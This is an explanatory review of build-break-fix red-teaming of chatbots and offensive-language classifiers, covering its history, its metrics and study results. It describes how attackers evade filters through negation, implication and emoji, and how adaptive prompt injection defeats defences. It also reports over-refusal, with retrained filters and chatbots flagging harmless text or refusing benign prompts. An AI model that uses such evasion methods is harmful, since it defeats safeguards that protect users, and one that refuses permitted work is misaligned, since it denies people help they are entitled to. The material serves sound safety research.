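# Human attack testing of chatbots: the build-break-fix cycle and what it shows about safety

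## What the build-break-fix cycle is and where it came from

In a build-break-fix cycle, developers make a chatbot safer by training a system, paying people to make it fail, retraining it on the failures, and then having people attack it again. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook's research laboratory brought the method to conversational AI in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They took the name and much of the idea from a programming contest. The system is either a dialogue model (a language model that writes replies in a conversation, also called a chatbot) or a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attackers are usually crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

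The method is needed because a chatbot's good behaviour in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave under attack. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* when they compared two versions of a Facebook chatbot. One had been trained only on Reddit discussions, while the other had been trained further on milder conversations written by crowdworkers. In small talk, an automatic filter flagged 8.1% of the first version's replies and 1.8% of the second's. The researchers then replayed conversations in which people had goaded a chatbot towards offensive language. Human judges accepted 57.2% of the first version's replies and 55% of the second's, so the milder training did not help against hostile users.

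Current systems still show the gap. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse). On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Those three may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Results were more uniform in an earlier version of the benchmark, for which MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, tested 39 models. None scored as well under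 attack as on its ordinary safety rating.

### Four steps and two targets

Dinan and colleagues laid out the cycle in four steps:

1. **Build.** Train a classifier to detect offensive messages. Their first one learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. **Break.** Ask crowdworkers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe.
3. **Fix.** Train a new classifier on those messages, together with the earlier training data.
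4. **Repeat.** Put the new classifier in front of the crowdworkers and start again.

One pass of attack and repair is called a round. The instructions told workers to treat a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. The researchers chose this wording to leave much to each worker's judgement, because they did not want to impose their own definition.

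In this version the target is the classifier. An attacker beats it by writing an offensive message that it labels safe, so the offensive words are the attacker's. Xu and colleagues had their attackers target the dialogue model instead. An attacker then succeeds when the chatbot writes an unsafe reply, and the attacker's own messages may be mild. This also takes longer. A single message is enough to show that a classifier has failed, but Xu and colleagues' attackers held 14-turn conversations with the chatbot and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other workers later checked the labels.

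Many chatbots combine the two targets in a two-stage system. The classifier screens both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and if it flags either, the user receives a stock reply. An attacker then has to draw out an unsafe reply that the classifier also misses. Attacks on one target can also help repair the other. Xu and colleagues used their attacks on chatbots to train a better classifier, which then screened an unchanged dialogue model. This kind of repair can make the classifier too strict, so that it interrupts normal conversations by flagging harmless remarks.

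### From programming contests to crowdworkers

The name comes from computer security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) described a contest they designed because existing ones rewarded people for breaking software and seldom for building it securely. It had three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first wrote a program to a published specification, such as a pair of programs simulating a bank and a cash machine. Other teams then searched the source code for defects and had to prove each one with a test case, which the contest's computers ran against a reference program. In the last phase, the builders fixed the defects. Builders lost four times as many points for a security flaw as for an ordinary bug. Breakers who found the same flaw shared the points for it, so rarely found flaws earned each finder more. The three contests held in 2015 drew 116 teams.

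The organisers used fixes largely to count distinct flaws. If one repair dealt with several failing test cases, they concluded that those cases had exposed the same flaw and counted it once. In the spring 2015 contest, builders dealt with 2,252 test cases through 375 fixes. Counting successful attacks on a chatbot poses the same difficulty, since a hundred successful messages may exploit a single weakness, and retraining a model doesn't show as clearly which messages share one. The contest ended after the repairs, so nobody attacked the repaired programs. Ruef and colleagues conceded that breakers might miss some defects because they lacked the time or skill, or went for the easy ones. Teams that had built a qualifying program were significantly better at finding security flaws.

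Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted the contest to software that processes language. They complained that developers train and test such software on samples of the same kind of text, so a system can ignore whatever is rare in the sample and still score well. They also expected users to try to break any released system "for fun". In the main task, systems had to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers slightly altered a real sentence and succeeded if a system labelled one version correctly and the other wrongly. For example, "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" are both praise, but a simple system may treat "mad" as negative. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six systems.

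This contest had a scoring phase instead of a fixing phase. It also had no equivalent of the reference program used in the programmers' contest to check whether software was faulty. Only people could judge whether a sentence was praise or an insult, and the organisers found some of the breakers' own labels questionable.

Researchers were paying crowdworkers to break models before either contest. In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, offered Mechanical Turk workers up to 50 cents for a web page that fooled a classifier for hate speech or adult content, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The hate-speech classifier got 27% of the workers' pages wrong, compared with 9% of the pages in a conventional sample check. The researchers did not settle how best to retrain on such errors, and warned that training a model on too many of its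 worst mistakes could do serious damage.

Dinan and colleagues combined these elements. They used crowdworkers in place of the research teams and retrained the classifier after each round of attacks. Crowdworkers then attacked the new classifier and found it harder to beat as the rounds went on. One of the cases Dinan and colleagues had in mind was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after users attacked it.

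Machine-learning researchers already had a related procedure, adversarial training, in which an algorithm finds the failures. With images, a program can alter the pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's label. Developers then train on the altered picture with its correct label. Text is harder because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A program that swaps words until the classifier labels a message safe may have produced a message that really is safe, whereas a human attacker can tell whether it is still offensive. There is a little evidence on this point from the 2017 contest, where the two teams that relied on linguistic strategies scored 31.17 and 28.66 as breakers, and the two that generated their changes by machine scored 19.28 and 7.48. The contrast is less sharp now that language models can write fluent attacks. Human attacks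 are also hard to gather in large numbers. Each of the first three rounds in the 2019 study yielded only 1,000 messages.

### Counting the failures

Studies of classifiers mostly report precision, recall and F1. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are offensive, and that a classifier flags 110 messages, of which 80 are offensive. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive: 80 out of 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

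F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, the F1 is 76%. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays near the lower of precision and recall. A classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, giving an F1 of only 18%.

Accuracy would be misleading here because most messages are safe. The classifier in the example makes 50 mistakes (20 misses and 30 false alarms), so it is 95% accurate, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. Averaging the F1 scores for safe and offensive messages, weighted by how common each class is, has the same problem. On the first round of attacks in the 2019 study, the original classifier caught no offensive messages, yet its weighted F1 was 84%. Dinan and colleagues therefore preferred F1 for the offensive class alone, and Xu and colleagues used the same measure.

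F1 also depends on how common offensive messages are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were offensive, the same classifier would catch 8 of them. It would still flag one in thirty harmless messages, or 33 in total, so its F1 would fall to 31%. Dinan and colleagues used nine safe messages for every offensive one, so their scores do not carry over directly to a service where abuse is much rarer.

The usual measure for attacks on dialogue models is the attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have produced an unsafe result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates mean very little. A rate may be calculated per message, per conversation or per task, and may be based on one try or many. If a request gets through 1% of the time, someone who can repeat it 392 times has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²)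 of succeeding at least once. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 replies per request, any of which could count as a success, and another scored 31% with one reply per request.

Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, also distort the rate. Suppose half of all attacks on a chatbot succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but counts 30% of the failures as successes. The reported rate is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50%, or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with the same overall accuracy on two equally vulnerable systems can report 60% for one and 46% for the other if it makes different kinds of mistake on each. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe, so both of their headline percentages may be somewhat high.

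### Fixed tests and live tests

It also matters a lot whether attackers can adapt to the system's replies. They can in a live test, but with a fixed test set, researchers replay stored attacks against every model.

Xu and colleagues compared their chatbots on a fixed set of 180 attack conversations. Each chatbot received the same conversation openings and wrote the next reply to each, which three people then judged. This avoids a problem with live attacks, where one chatbot may happen to face more experienced crowdworkers than another, and the scores will partly reflect that difference.

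However, stored attacks are biased against the model that people were attacking when they wrote them. The first-round attacks in the 2019 study are an extreme case. The set includes only messages that the original classifier had passed as safe, so that classifier scores zero by design, and comparing a later classifier with it exaggerates the improvement. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a milder form of this bias in tests of language understanding, where the attack data disproportionately lowered the score of the model that people had attacked. Xu and colleagues drew their 180 conversations from attacks on several chatbots, so the bias is spread across those chatbots but still present.

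The more serious weakness is that stored attacks stay the same after a defence changes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an example from AI agents, which attackers can mislead by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Attacks from a fixed set rarely succeeded against the best-performing defences, but up to 50% succeeded once the attackers adapted. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the fixed set had 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 vulnerable ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adapting attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues is also a fixed test, with one message per attempt,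 so its 18.65% describes attackers who try a known trick once and do not follow up.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, made the general case for live testing because models were outgrowing fixed benchmarks, in one case within a year. On their platform, people try to fool the best available models over several rounds, and the models are scored by their error rate. This score depends on the attackers as well as the model, so a system can look safe because its testers were inexperienced or gave up early.

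The same attack can be used in both kinds of test. Crowdworkers wrote the 2019 messages while watching a classifier respond, and Dinan and colleagues then released them publicly, round by round. The messages are now a fixed test set that other researchers can run against new classifiers and other developers can use as training data.

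## Round-by-round experiments against an offensive-language classifier

Dinan and colleagues further trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, to detect offensive language, using about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. The classifier did well on the standard test, with an F1 of 83.4% on held-back comments, compared with 71.4% for a simpler classifier that averages the vectors of the words in a message. But when crowdworkers wrote messages to fool it, it classified about three-quarters of them as safe.

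### The game and the control group

Workers played a game in which they tried to write a message that was "not ok" to send to someone they had just met online, but that the system would mark as "ok". The researchers chose an online acquaintance as the recipient to suggest a public forum. Workers won a point for each message that got through, up to five per game, and had two tries at each point so that they could learn from a failure. Points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Half the time the screen also showed a suggested topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

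Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks. In the first round, workers only had to get a message past the original classifier, but in the second and third they had to get it past both the original and the newest repaired version. After each round, the researchers set aside 100 attacks for testing and 100 for tuning, and used the rest for retraining. They mixed in nine harmless messages for every attack. These came from a collection of small talk between strangers, and two crowdworkers had checked each one.

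A classifier might improve after a round simply because it has more examples to learn from. To check this, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who had no classifier to beat but otherwise followed the same instructions. They trained three comparison classifiers on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of these messages.

### What happened when workers attacked the repaired classifiers

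The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. It rose to 2.89 in a fourth collection, in which workers attacked the third repaired classifier with messages that continued a conversation.

An appendix to the paper gives the share of all submitted messages that got past both classifiers (in the first round, past the only one). These shares can be checked against the workers' scores. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, a worker wins a point with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², and the expected score is five times that.

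| Collection | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got through | Score expected from that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 4.67 |
| Round 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 2.63 |
| Round 3 | 1.6 | 18.3% | 1.66 |
| With a conversation | 2.89 | 76.8% | 4.73 |

The first three shares nearly reproduce the scores, but the fourth does not. A score of 2.89 would need a share of about 35%, less than half the reported figure. The paper does not explain the difference, and one of the two numbers may be a mistake. By both measures, the classifier seems to have been easier to beat in conversation than in the third round, but the size of the gap differs widely between them. The case for giving a classifier the conversation therefore needs other evidence, which the retraining experiment below provides.

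Scores could also have fallen because the workers were running out of ideas or losing interest. The original classifier's results on all three rounds help to rule this out. It flagged 25.7% of messages in the first round, 24.3% in the second and 16.9% in the third, so the messages became, if anything, harder to catch. The repaired classifiers flagged 68.4% of the second-round messages and 81% of the third-round ones. In each of these rounds, the repaired classifier missed less than 1% of messages that the original caught. This comparison of old and new classifiers on the same fresh attacks is the study's best evidence that the repairs worked.

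The classifier is still far from secure. In the third round, crowdworkers who had two tries and no financial stake in the result won about a third of the available points. At a success rate of 18.3% per try, someone with ten independent tries would get at least one message through about 87% of the time.

### From swearing to implication

The attacks were also worded differently from ordinary offensive messages. Using a list of obscene words, Dinan and colleagues found profanity in 18.2% of the ordinary messages but 2.6% of first-round attacks, 1.5% of second-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of third-round attacks. Earlier research had found that such classifiers handle negation poorly, and the workers seem to have discovered this for themselves.

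People who did not know where the messages came from then labelled 100 ordinary messages and 100 first-round attacks. They found negation in 23% of the attacks and 12% of the ordinary messages, and figurative language in 19% and 11%. Attacks more often depended on knowledge of the world (14% against 8%), such as what many cultures find disgusting to eat. Bullying made up 28% of the attacks and 60% of the ordinary messages, while abuse of legally protected groups made up 25% and 16%. Differences of a few points mean little in samples of 100, but the larger ones fit the explanation that the Wikipedia classifier had mostly learned to recognise rude words, so workers got past it by being offensive without them.

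If a classifier is trained only on ordinary offensive messages, its training data will include few of the kind that attackers write once the obvious ones fail.

### Scores on the stored attacks

The researchers tested every classifier on the attacks they had set aside, on ordinary offensive messages, and on Wikipedia comments. The table gives F1 for the offensive class as a percentage.

| Test messages | Original classifier | 3,000 ordinary messages added | One round of attacks added | Two rounds added | Three rounds added |
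|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0* | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0* | 31.8 | 0* | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0* | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0* | 59.9 |
| All attacks | 0* | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

The asterisks mark scores that are zero by design, which affect the original classifier and two of the repaired ones. The second-round set contains only messages that the once-repaired classifier had let through, and the third-round set contains only messages that the twice-repaired classifier had let through. This is why the once-repaired classifier appears to beat its successor on third-round attacks, by 32.1% to 0, and why its 40.6% score on all attacks looks no better than the 41.8% from ordinary data.

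The main comparison is between a classifier trained with 3,000 ordinary messages and one trained with 3,000 attacks. Across all attack rounds, the first scored 41.8% and the second scored 67.6%. The first caught 86 of the 300 stored attacks, and the second caught 195. The difference was largest in the third round, where the first caught 8 of 100 attacks and the second caught 50.

This comparison favours the attack data, since the test attacks came from the same rounds as the training attacks and probably share many of the same tricks. A fairer comparison tests the two classifiers trained on only 1,000 extra messages each against third-round attacks, which neither had seen in training. The classifier trained with attack data caught 22 out of 100, and the one trained with ordinary data caught 7. The selection of third-round messages puts the attack data at a disadvantage, because every one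 had already fooled a classifier trained partly on the same first-round attacks. Both counts are small, but they suggest that attack data also helps against later attacks. Later studies compare the two kinds of data under tighter controls.

None of these scores measures how a repaired classifier would do against people attacking it. The final classifier scored 59.9% on third-round attacks after training on 800 messages from the same round, all of which workers had written to beat its predecessor, so it had already learned some of their tricks. Even so, half of the stored third-round attacks got past it, and nobody then attacked it with single messages to find out which tricks people would try next. Only the workers' scores measure how people respond to a repaired classifier, and for single messages those scores stop at the second repair.

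### Messages that are offensive only in context

For the fourth collection, workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to add an offensive reply that the classifier would mark as safe. The classifier read each reply alone, so it could miss replies that were offensive only in context. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless on its own but not as an answer to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. Most of the published examples are much milder, such as a put-down about the other person's job. Replies could also be shorter because the conversation supplied part of the meaning, and they averaged 37 characters, compared with 46 for third-round attacks.

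The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies and trained new classifiers on them, some with access to the conversation and some without. Averaged over five training runs, F1 was 59.0% without the conversation and 66.4% with it. The gain was smaller when the earlier conversation was not marked off from the reply being classified, with F1 rising from 56.8% to 60.5%. For the simpler word-averaging classifier, adding the conversation lowered F1 from 37.1% to 23.6%, presumably because the extra words obscured the reply.

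This is firmer evidence than the workers' scores, since both versions were tested on the same replies and differed only in what they could read. But context mattered only so much in this set. The classifier that never saw the conversation still reached 59.0%, so many of the replies must have been recognizable as offensive without it. Nobody attacked the improved classifier live. The score of 2.89 came from its predecessor, which had trained only on single messages and so had to judge a new kind of message without seeing the conversation.

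### The cost in false alarms

On Wikipedia comments, the repaired classifiers caught slightly more offensive comments but raised many more false alarms. Over the three repairs, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 78.6%, then 73.3%, then 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the original classifier would catch 815 and wrongly flag about 141 harmless ones. The final one would catch 861 and wrongly flag about 346, which is between four and five more false alarms for each additional offensive comment caught.

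Training on ordinary data hurt performance much less. After 3,000 ordinary messages, precision on Wikipedia comments was 82.2% and recall was 82%. In small talk, the classifier trained on attacks wrongly flagged 82 of 2,700 harmless messages, compared with 26 for the one trained on ordinary data.

One likely cause is that the attackers looked only for offensive messages that the classifier passed, and nobody looked for harmless messages that it flagged. Every subtle or figurative message in the new training data was offensive, and the harmless examples were plain small talk, so a classifier could do well by flagging subtle language in general. The researchers also set each classifier's threshold to get the best F1 on attack or ordinary messages, not on Wikipedia comments. That choice may explain some of the lost precision, and a different threshold might recover it.

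Developers of newer filters face the same trade-off. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, retrained on 1,000 examples to resist adversarial prompts. Its precision fell by 9.8 percentage points overall and by 13.5 points on adversarial prompts. The paper defends the loss by arguing that a missed harmful prompt can lead to real harm, while a false alarm only causes an unnecessary refusal.

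That argument is reasonable for a single message, but a service has to consider all of its false alarms, which make up a larger share of its flags when abuse is rare. If one Wikipedia comment in a hundred were offensive instead of roughly one in ten, and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 34% for the original classifier and about 18% for the one repaired three times. More than four in five of the repaired classifier's flags would then be wrong.

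Chatbots can overreact in a similar way, by refusing harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and Zhang took stored attacks that sometimes worked on a small Llama model and trained the model on its own safe replies to them. The attack success rate, measured per prompt, fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32%, and refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Training the model on harmless prompts instead left refusals of plain prompts almost unchanged, so the attack data caused the increase.

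Gupta and colleagues then added one harmless look-alike for each attack. Refusals fell to 49% for look-alikes and 14.3% for plain prompts, reversing much but not all of the earlier increase. However, the attack success rate rose to 5.1%.

### Attacking in both directions

A larger experiment on hate speech had built this remedy into the cycle several years earlier. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked attackers to look for both hateful messages that the classifier passed and harmless ones that it flagged. Hate speech is a narrower category than offensive language. They defined it as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation, so an insult to one person did not count.

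The researchers hired 20 attackers at £16 an hour instead of using anonymous crowdworkers. Over about four months, they trained the attackers, gave them feedback and held daily meetings. The first classifier was trained on 468,928 messages from 11 existing datasets. The team attacked it and three successors over four rounds of about 10,000 messages each. Other team members checked the labels, and experts settled disputes.

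From the second round on, half of the messages were altered versions of the other half. Attackers wrote these versions without seeing the classifier's response. They changed as little as possible to reverse the label, for example by turning an attack on a group into a complaint about the local council. A classifier that relies on the mention of a group, or on an angry tone, will get one message in each pair wrong.

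| Round | All messages that fooled the classifier | Hateful messages passed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The share of messages that fooled the classifier halved over the first three rounds and then stopped falling. All the improvement after the second round came from harmless messages. Hateful messages fooled the classifier slightly more often in the last two rounds than in the second. This breakdown follows the paper's table. The paper's prose swaps the figures for hateful and harmless messages, but only the table's order reproduces the first round's total.

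Vidgen and colleagues concluded that the fooling rate may understate the classifier's progress on hateful messages, because the attackers were improving too. The researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses before the second round. In the third, the attackers drew on real hateful material from the internet, and in the fourth, each studied hatred of a particular group. The share of hateful messages that relied on mockery or implication rose from 15% in the second round to 29% in the fourth. Across the study, these messages fooled the classifiers 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for open threats.

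Agreement between people also fell, from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Some successful attacks in the later rounds may therefore be messages on which reasonable people differ, and retraining will not settle those disagreements.

Vidgen and colleagues kept failed attacks as well as successful ones, so no classifier was bound to score zero on their test sets. They measured performance by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless messages. On fourth-round messages, the four classifiers scored 60.9%, 60.9%, 74.8% and 76%. The first repair therefore made no difference on these later attacks, while the second raised the score by 13.9 points and the third by 1.2. Adding the fourth round's training messages didn't improve performance on that round's test set.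 A classifier trained on all the earlier data scored 73.9%, and one also trained on the fourth round scored 72.9%.

The attackers' habits also affected the scores. In the second round, the classifier did well on held-out messages from people whose other messages it had trained on, but much worse on messages from people absent from its training data. Some attackers had reused templates, changing only the name of the group. The researchers banned templates and drew about half of each test set from people who weren't in the training data. Dinan and colleagues report no such separation, so their scores on stored attacks may be too high for the same reason.

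Some evidence suggests that working in both directions limited false alarms. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, the once-repaired version recognised 91% of the hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower score on harmless sentences than the original classifier's. The final classifier, which had learned from two rounds of matched pairs, recognised 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones. However, the weaknesses that the researchers listed for attackers in the second round overlap with those that HateCheck tests, so HateCheck partly tested what the researchers had taught the classifier.

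### A new kind of attack

In 2021 a group that included some of the same researchers restarted the cycle, this time requiring every attack to include at least one emoji. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) began with a stronger model trained on all four earlier rounds. Its predecessors had become steadily harder to fool, but ten trained attackers fooled this model more than 60% of the time. That rate was 35 percentage points above the previous round's and higher than the rate against the first classifier.

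The earlier rounds contained few emoji, and the classifier interpreted them poorly. Its accuracy was 3% on simple test sentences in which emoji stood for both the targeted group and part of the abuse.

The first repair fixed much of the problem. After training on about 2,000 new messages, half of them altered to reverse the label, the rate at which attackers fooled the classifier fell by 24 points. The second repair lowered it by only one more point. F1 on emoji messages rose from 49% to 77% after the first repair and stayed at about 76% after the next two, while F1 on the earlier text-only attacks fell only from 85% to 84%. Meanwhile, the attackers went from using emoji as substitutes for words to using them for irony and mockery by the last round.

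Four rounds of repair had not prepared the classifier for a change that any user could have thought of. A fall in the fooling rate therefore depends on which kinds of attack people try. But once the attackers had found the gap, a week's work closed a large part of it. This supports continuing the cycle after release, even when the last round went well, since that result alone is little reason to trust a classifier.

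### Scores on ordinary posts

Most messages a filter reads are not attacks on it. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) retested the four classifiers from *Learning from the Worst* on stored attacks and on 3,000 dated Reddit posts, mostly written with no classifier in mind. From the first classifier to the fourth, macro F1 rose from 62.4% to 94.9% on HateCheck and from 58.3% to 81% on the stored attacks. On Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, the first classifier scored 59.8% and the fourth 59.2%, with a dip to about 55% in between.

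GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 70.8% on the Reddit posts with no special training, so the posts are not impossible to label. It scored only 57.3% on the stored attacks, far behind the fourth classifier. Choosing between the two models on the attack test alone would have meant picking the fourth classifier, which did worse on real posts. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since the people who labelled the Reddit posts were not following the rules that the attackers had learned.

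Researchers still use a classifier from this project as a standard hate-speech detector. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside eight others, including the commercial filters from OpenAI and Google, in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. Its F1 was 81.8% on text written by language models, close to the best score of 84.4%, but 54.9% on hate speech written by people. They also tested seven of the other detectors on the human text, and all seven did much worse there too. The best was a detector trained on tweets, at 66.3%.

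## Experiments in which crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself

A chatbot can give an unsafe reply to a polite question, and a classifier trained only on people's insults may not recognise it. Xu and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers attack chatbots in conversation, and trained a new classifier on the results. They called the method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

### How the attacks worked

Workers were asked to talk naturally with a chatbot while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. The worker spoke first, and each conversation had 14 turns, split about evenly between the two sides. After every reply, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or at least half. Developers could later use this scale to decide how strict to be, although the study's training data labeled replies only as safe or unsafe.

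At least three other workers then labelled every message, including the attacker's, as safe or as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or some other offence. These workers had to pass a test of at least ten questions, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%. According to the conference version of the study, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), a reply counted as unsafe if the attacker rated it at the top level, or if at least half of everyone who rated it, including the attacker, considered it unsafe to any degree.

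The attacker's vote alone could therefore decide how a reply was labelled. The researchers gave it this weight because attackers are more engaged in the conversation than people who only read it. But someone whose task is to provoke unsafe replies may also be quick to judge a reply unsafe. The checkers agreed only moderately on what was safe, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is typical for this kind of labelling. All the workers were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers acknowledged that voting can miss what offends only a minority.

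The workers produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote roughly a third of those. The chatbots gave at least one unsafe reply in 79% of conversations and three or more in 29%, but the attack success rate per reply was about 24%. These figures pool ten chatbots, including some that had already been repaired and one deliberately set to a hostile style.

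Offensive messages drew an unsafe reply about a third of the time, and inoffensive ones 12.9% of the time. The inoffensive attacks are harder to defend against because the user's message contains nothing offensive to filter, so the filter has to catch the reply. Workers became more successful with practice and with better instructions.

### The first repair: a filter that reads the conversation

The first repair produced a two-stage system. The researchers took a language model trained on Reddit discussions and trained it further as a safety classifier, using the Wikipedia comments, the ordinary and attack messages from the 2019 study, and 5,080 of the new conversations. They used the rest of the conversations for tuning and testing.

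The researchers varied how much of the conversation the classifier read. On the tuning data, F1 was 76.6% when it read only the message it was judging, 80.0% with one earlier message and 80.6% with three. Five earlier messages brought no further gain. The classifier also had to be used with the same amount of context it was trained on. A classifier trained on single messages scored only 66.5% when it received three earlier messages as well.

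When the classifier flags something, the system gives a stock reply that changes the subject to a topic picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones. This reply becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot can carry on naturally if the user takes up the new topic.

A filter needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads the system can remove it. The second repair is meant to avoid these problems by changing the chatbot itself.

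### The second repair: replacing unsafe replies in the training data

Training a chatbot on a conversation paired with a target reply makes that reply more likely. Xu and colleagues kept the unsafe examples in the training data but changed their target replies. A chatbot trained without any hostile messages would not have learned how to answer them, and these chatbots often copied the user's words.

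In one of their examples, a user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original target is "I accept that I hate you too." A chatbot that trains on this pair learns to answer hostility with more hostility. In the repaired version, the user's message is the same, but the target is now an offer to talk about something else, ending with "How about we talk about Party City?" (a chain of party-supply shops). The procedure has four steps:

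1. Run a safety classifier over the training examples.
2. If it flags the user's last message or the target reply, replace the target with a change of subject. Leave all other examples alone.
3. Train the chatbot on a mixture of replaced and ordinary examples.
4. Release the chatbot without the classifier.

In a comparison of smaller chatbots, an automatic filter flagged 6.8% of replies on Reddit discussions when the researchers had deleted the unsafe training examples, and 0.2% when they had instead kept those examples, replaced the target replies and given the examples extra weight.

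The mixture in the third step controls how cautious the chatbot becomes. With few replaced examples, the full-sized chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of Reddit discussions, and the automatic filter flagged 7.5% of its replies. With the mixture that the researchers chose, it changed the subject in 66.1% of those discussions, and the filter flagged 0.9% of its replies. The 2021 version of the paper gives 95.8% instead of 66.1%, without explaining the difference. Both figures are well above the roughly 30% of examples that a classifier flagged when the researchers cleaned their Reddit training data, so the chatbot was probably avoiding many harmless discussions. In small talk, it changed the subject only 0.2% of the time.

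The classifier that selected examples for this repair had not been trained on the new attack conversations. The retrained chatbot therefore learned nothing from those attacks, and only the filter's results show how useful they were as training data.

### Results on the stored attacks

The researchers compared the systems on their fixed set of 180 attack conversations and on 180 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which were not written to provoke a chatbot. To compare how engaging the chatbots were, the researchers showed raters one conversation with each of two chatbots and asked which chatbot they would rather talk to at length.

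| System | Acceptable replies to stored attacks | Acceptable replies to Wikipedia comments | Raters who preferred it to the unprotected chatbot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected chatbot | 55.0% | 67.8% | – | – |
| With the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 98.3% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With a better classifier, without the new attacks | 87.2% | 98.3% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier trained on the new attacks | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% | 0.3% |
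| The same, with a topic filter added | 96.6% | – | 51% | 4.8% |
| Retrained chatbot, no filter | 75.6% | 99.4% | 46% | 0.0% |

The unprotected chatbot gave 81 unacceptable replies to the 180 attacks. The better classifier reduced this to 23, and the one trained on the new attacks reduced it to 10. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a good filter. The new attack data accounts for at most the final drop of 13, which is small enough for chance to matter. The remaining failures were also milder. Judges thought 12.2% of the unprotected chatbot's replies would seem unsafe to at least half of people, compared with 0.6% (a single reply) for the system with the classifier trained on the new attacks.

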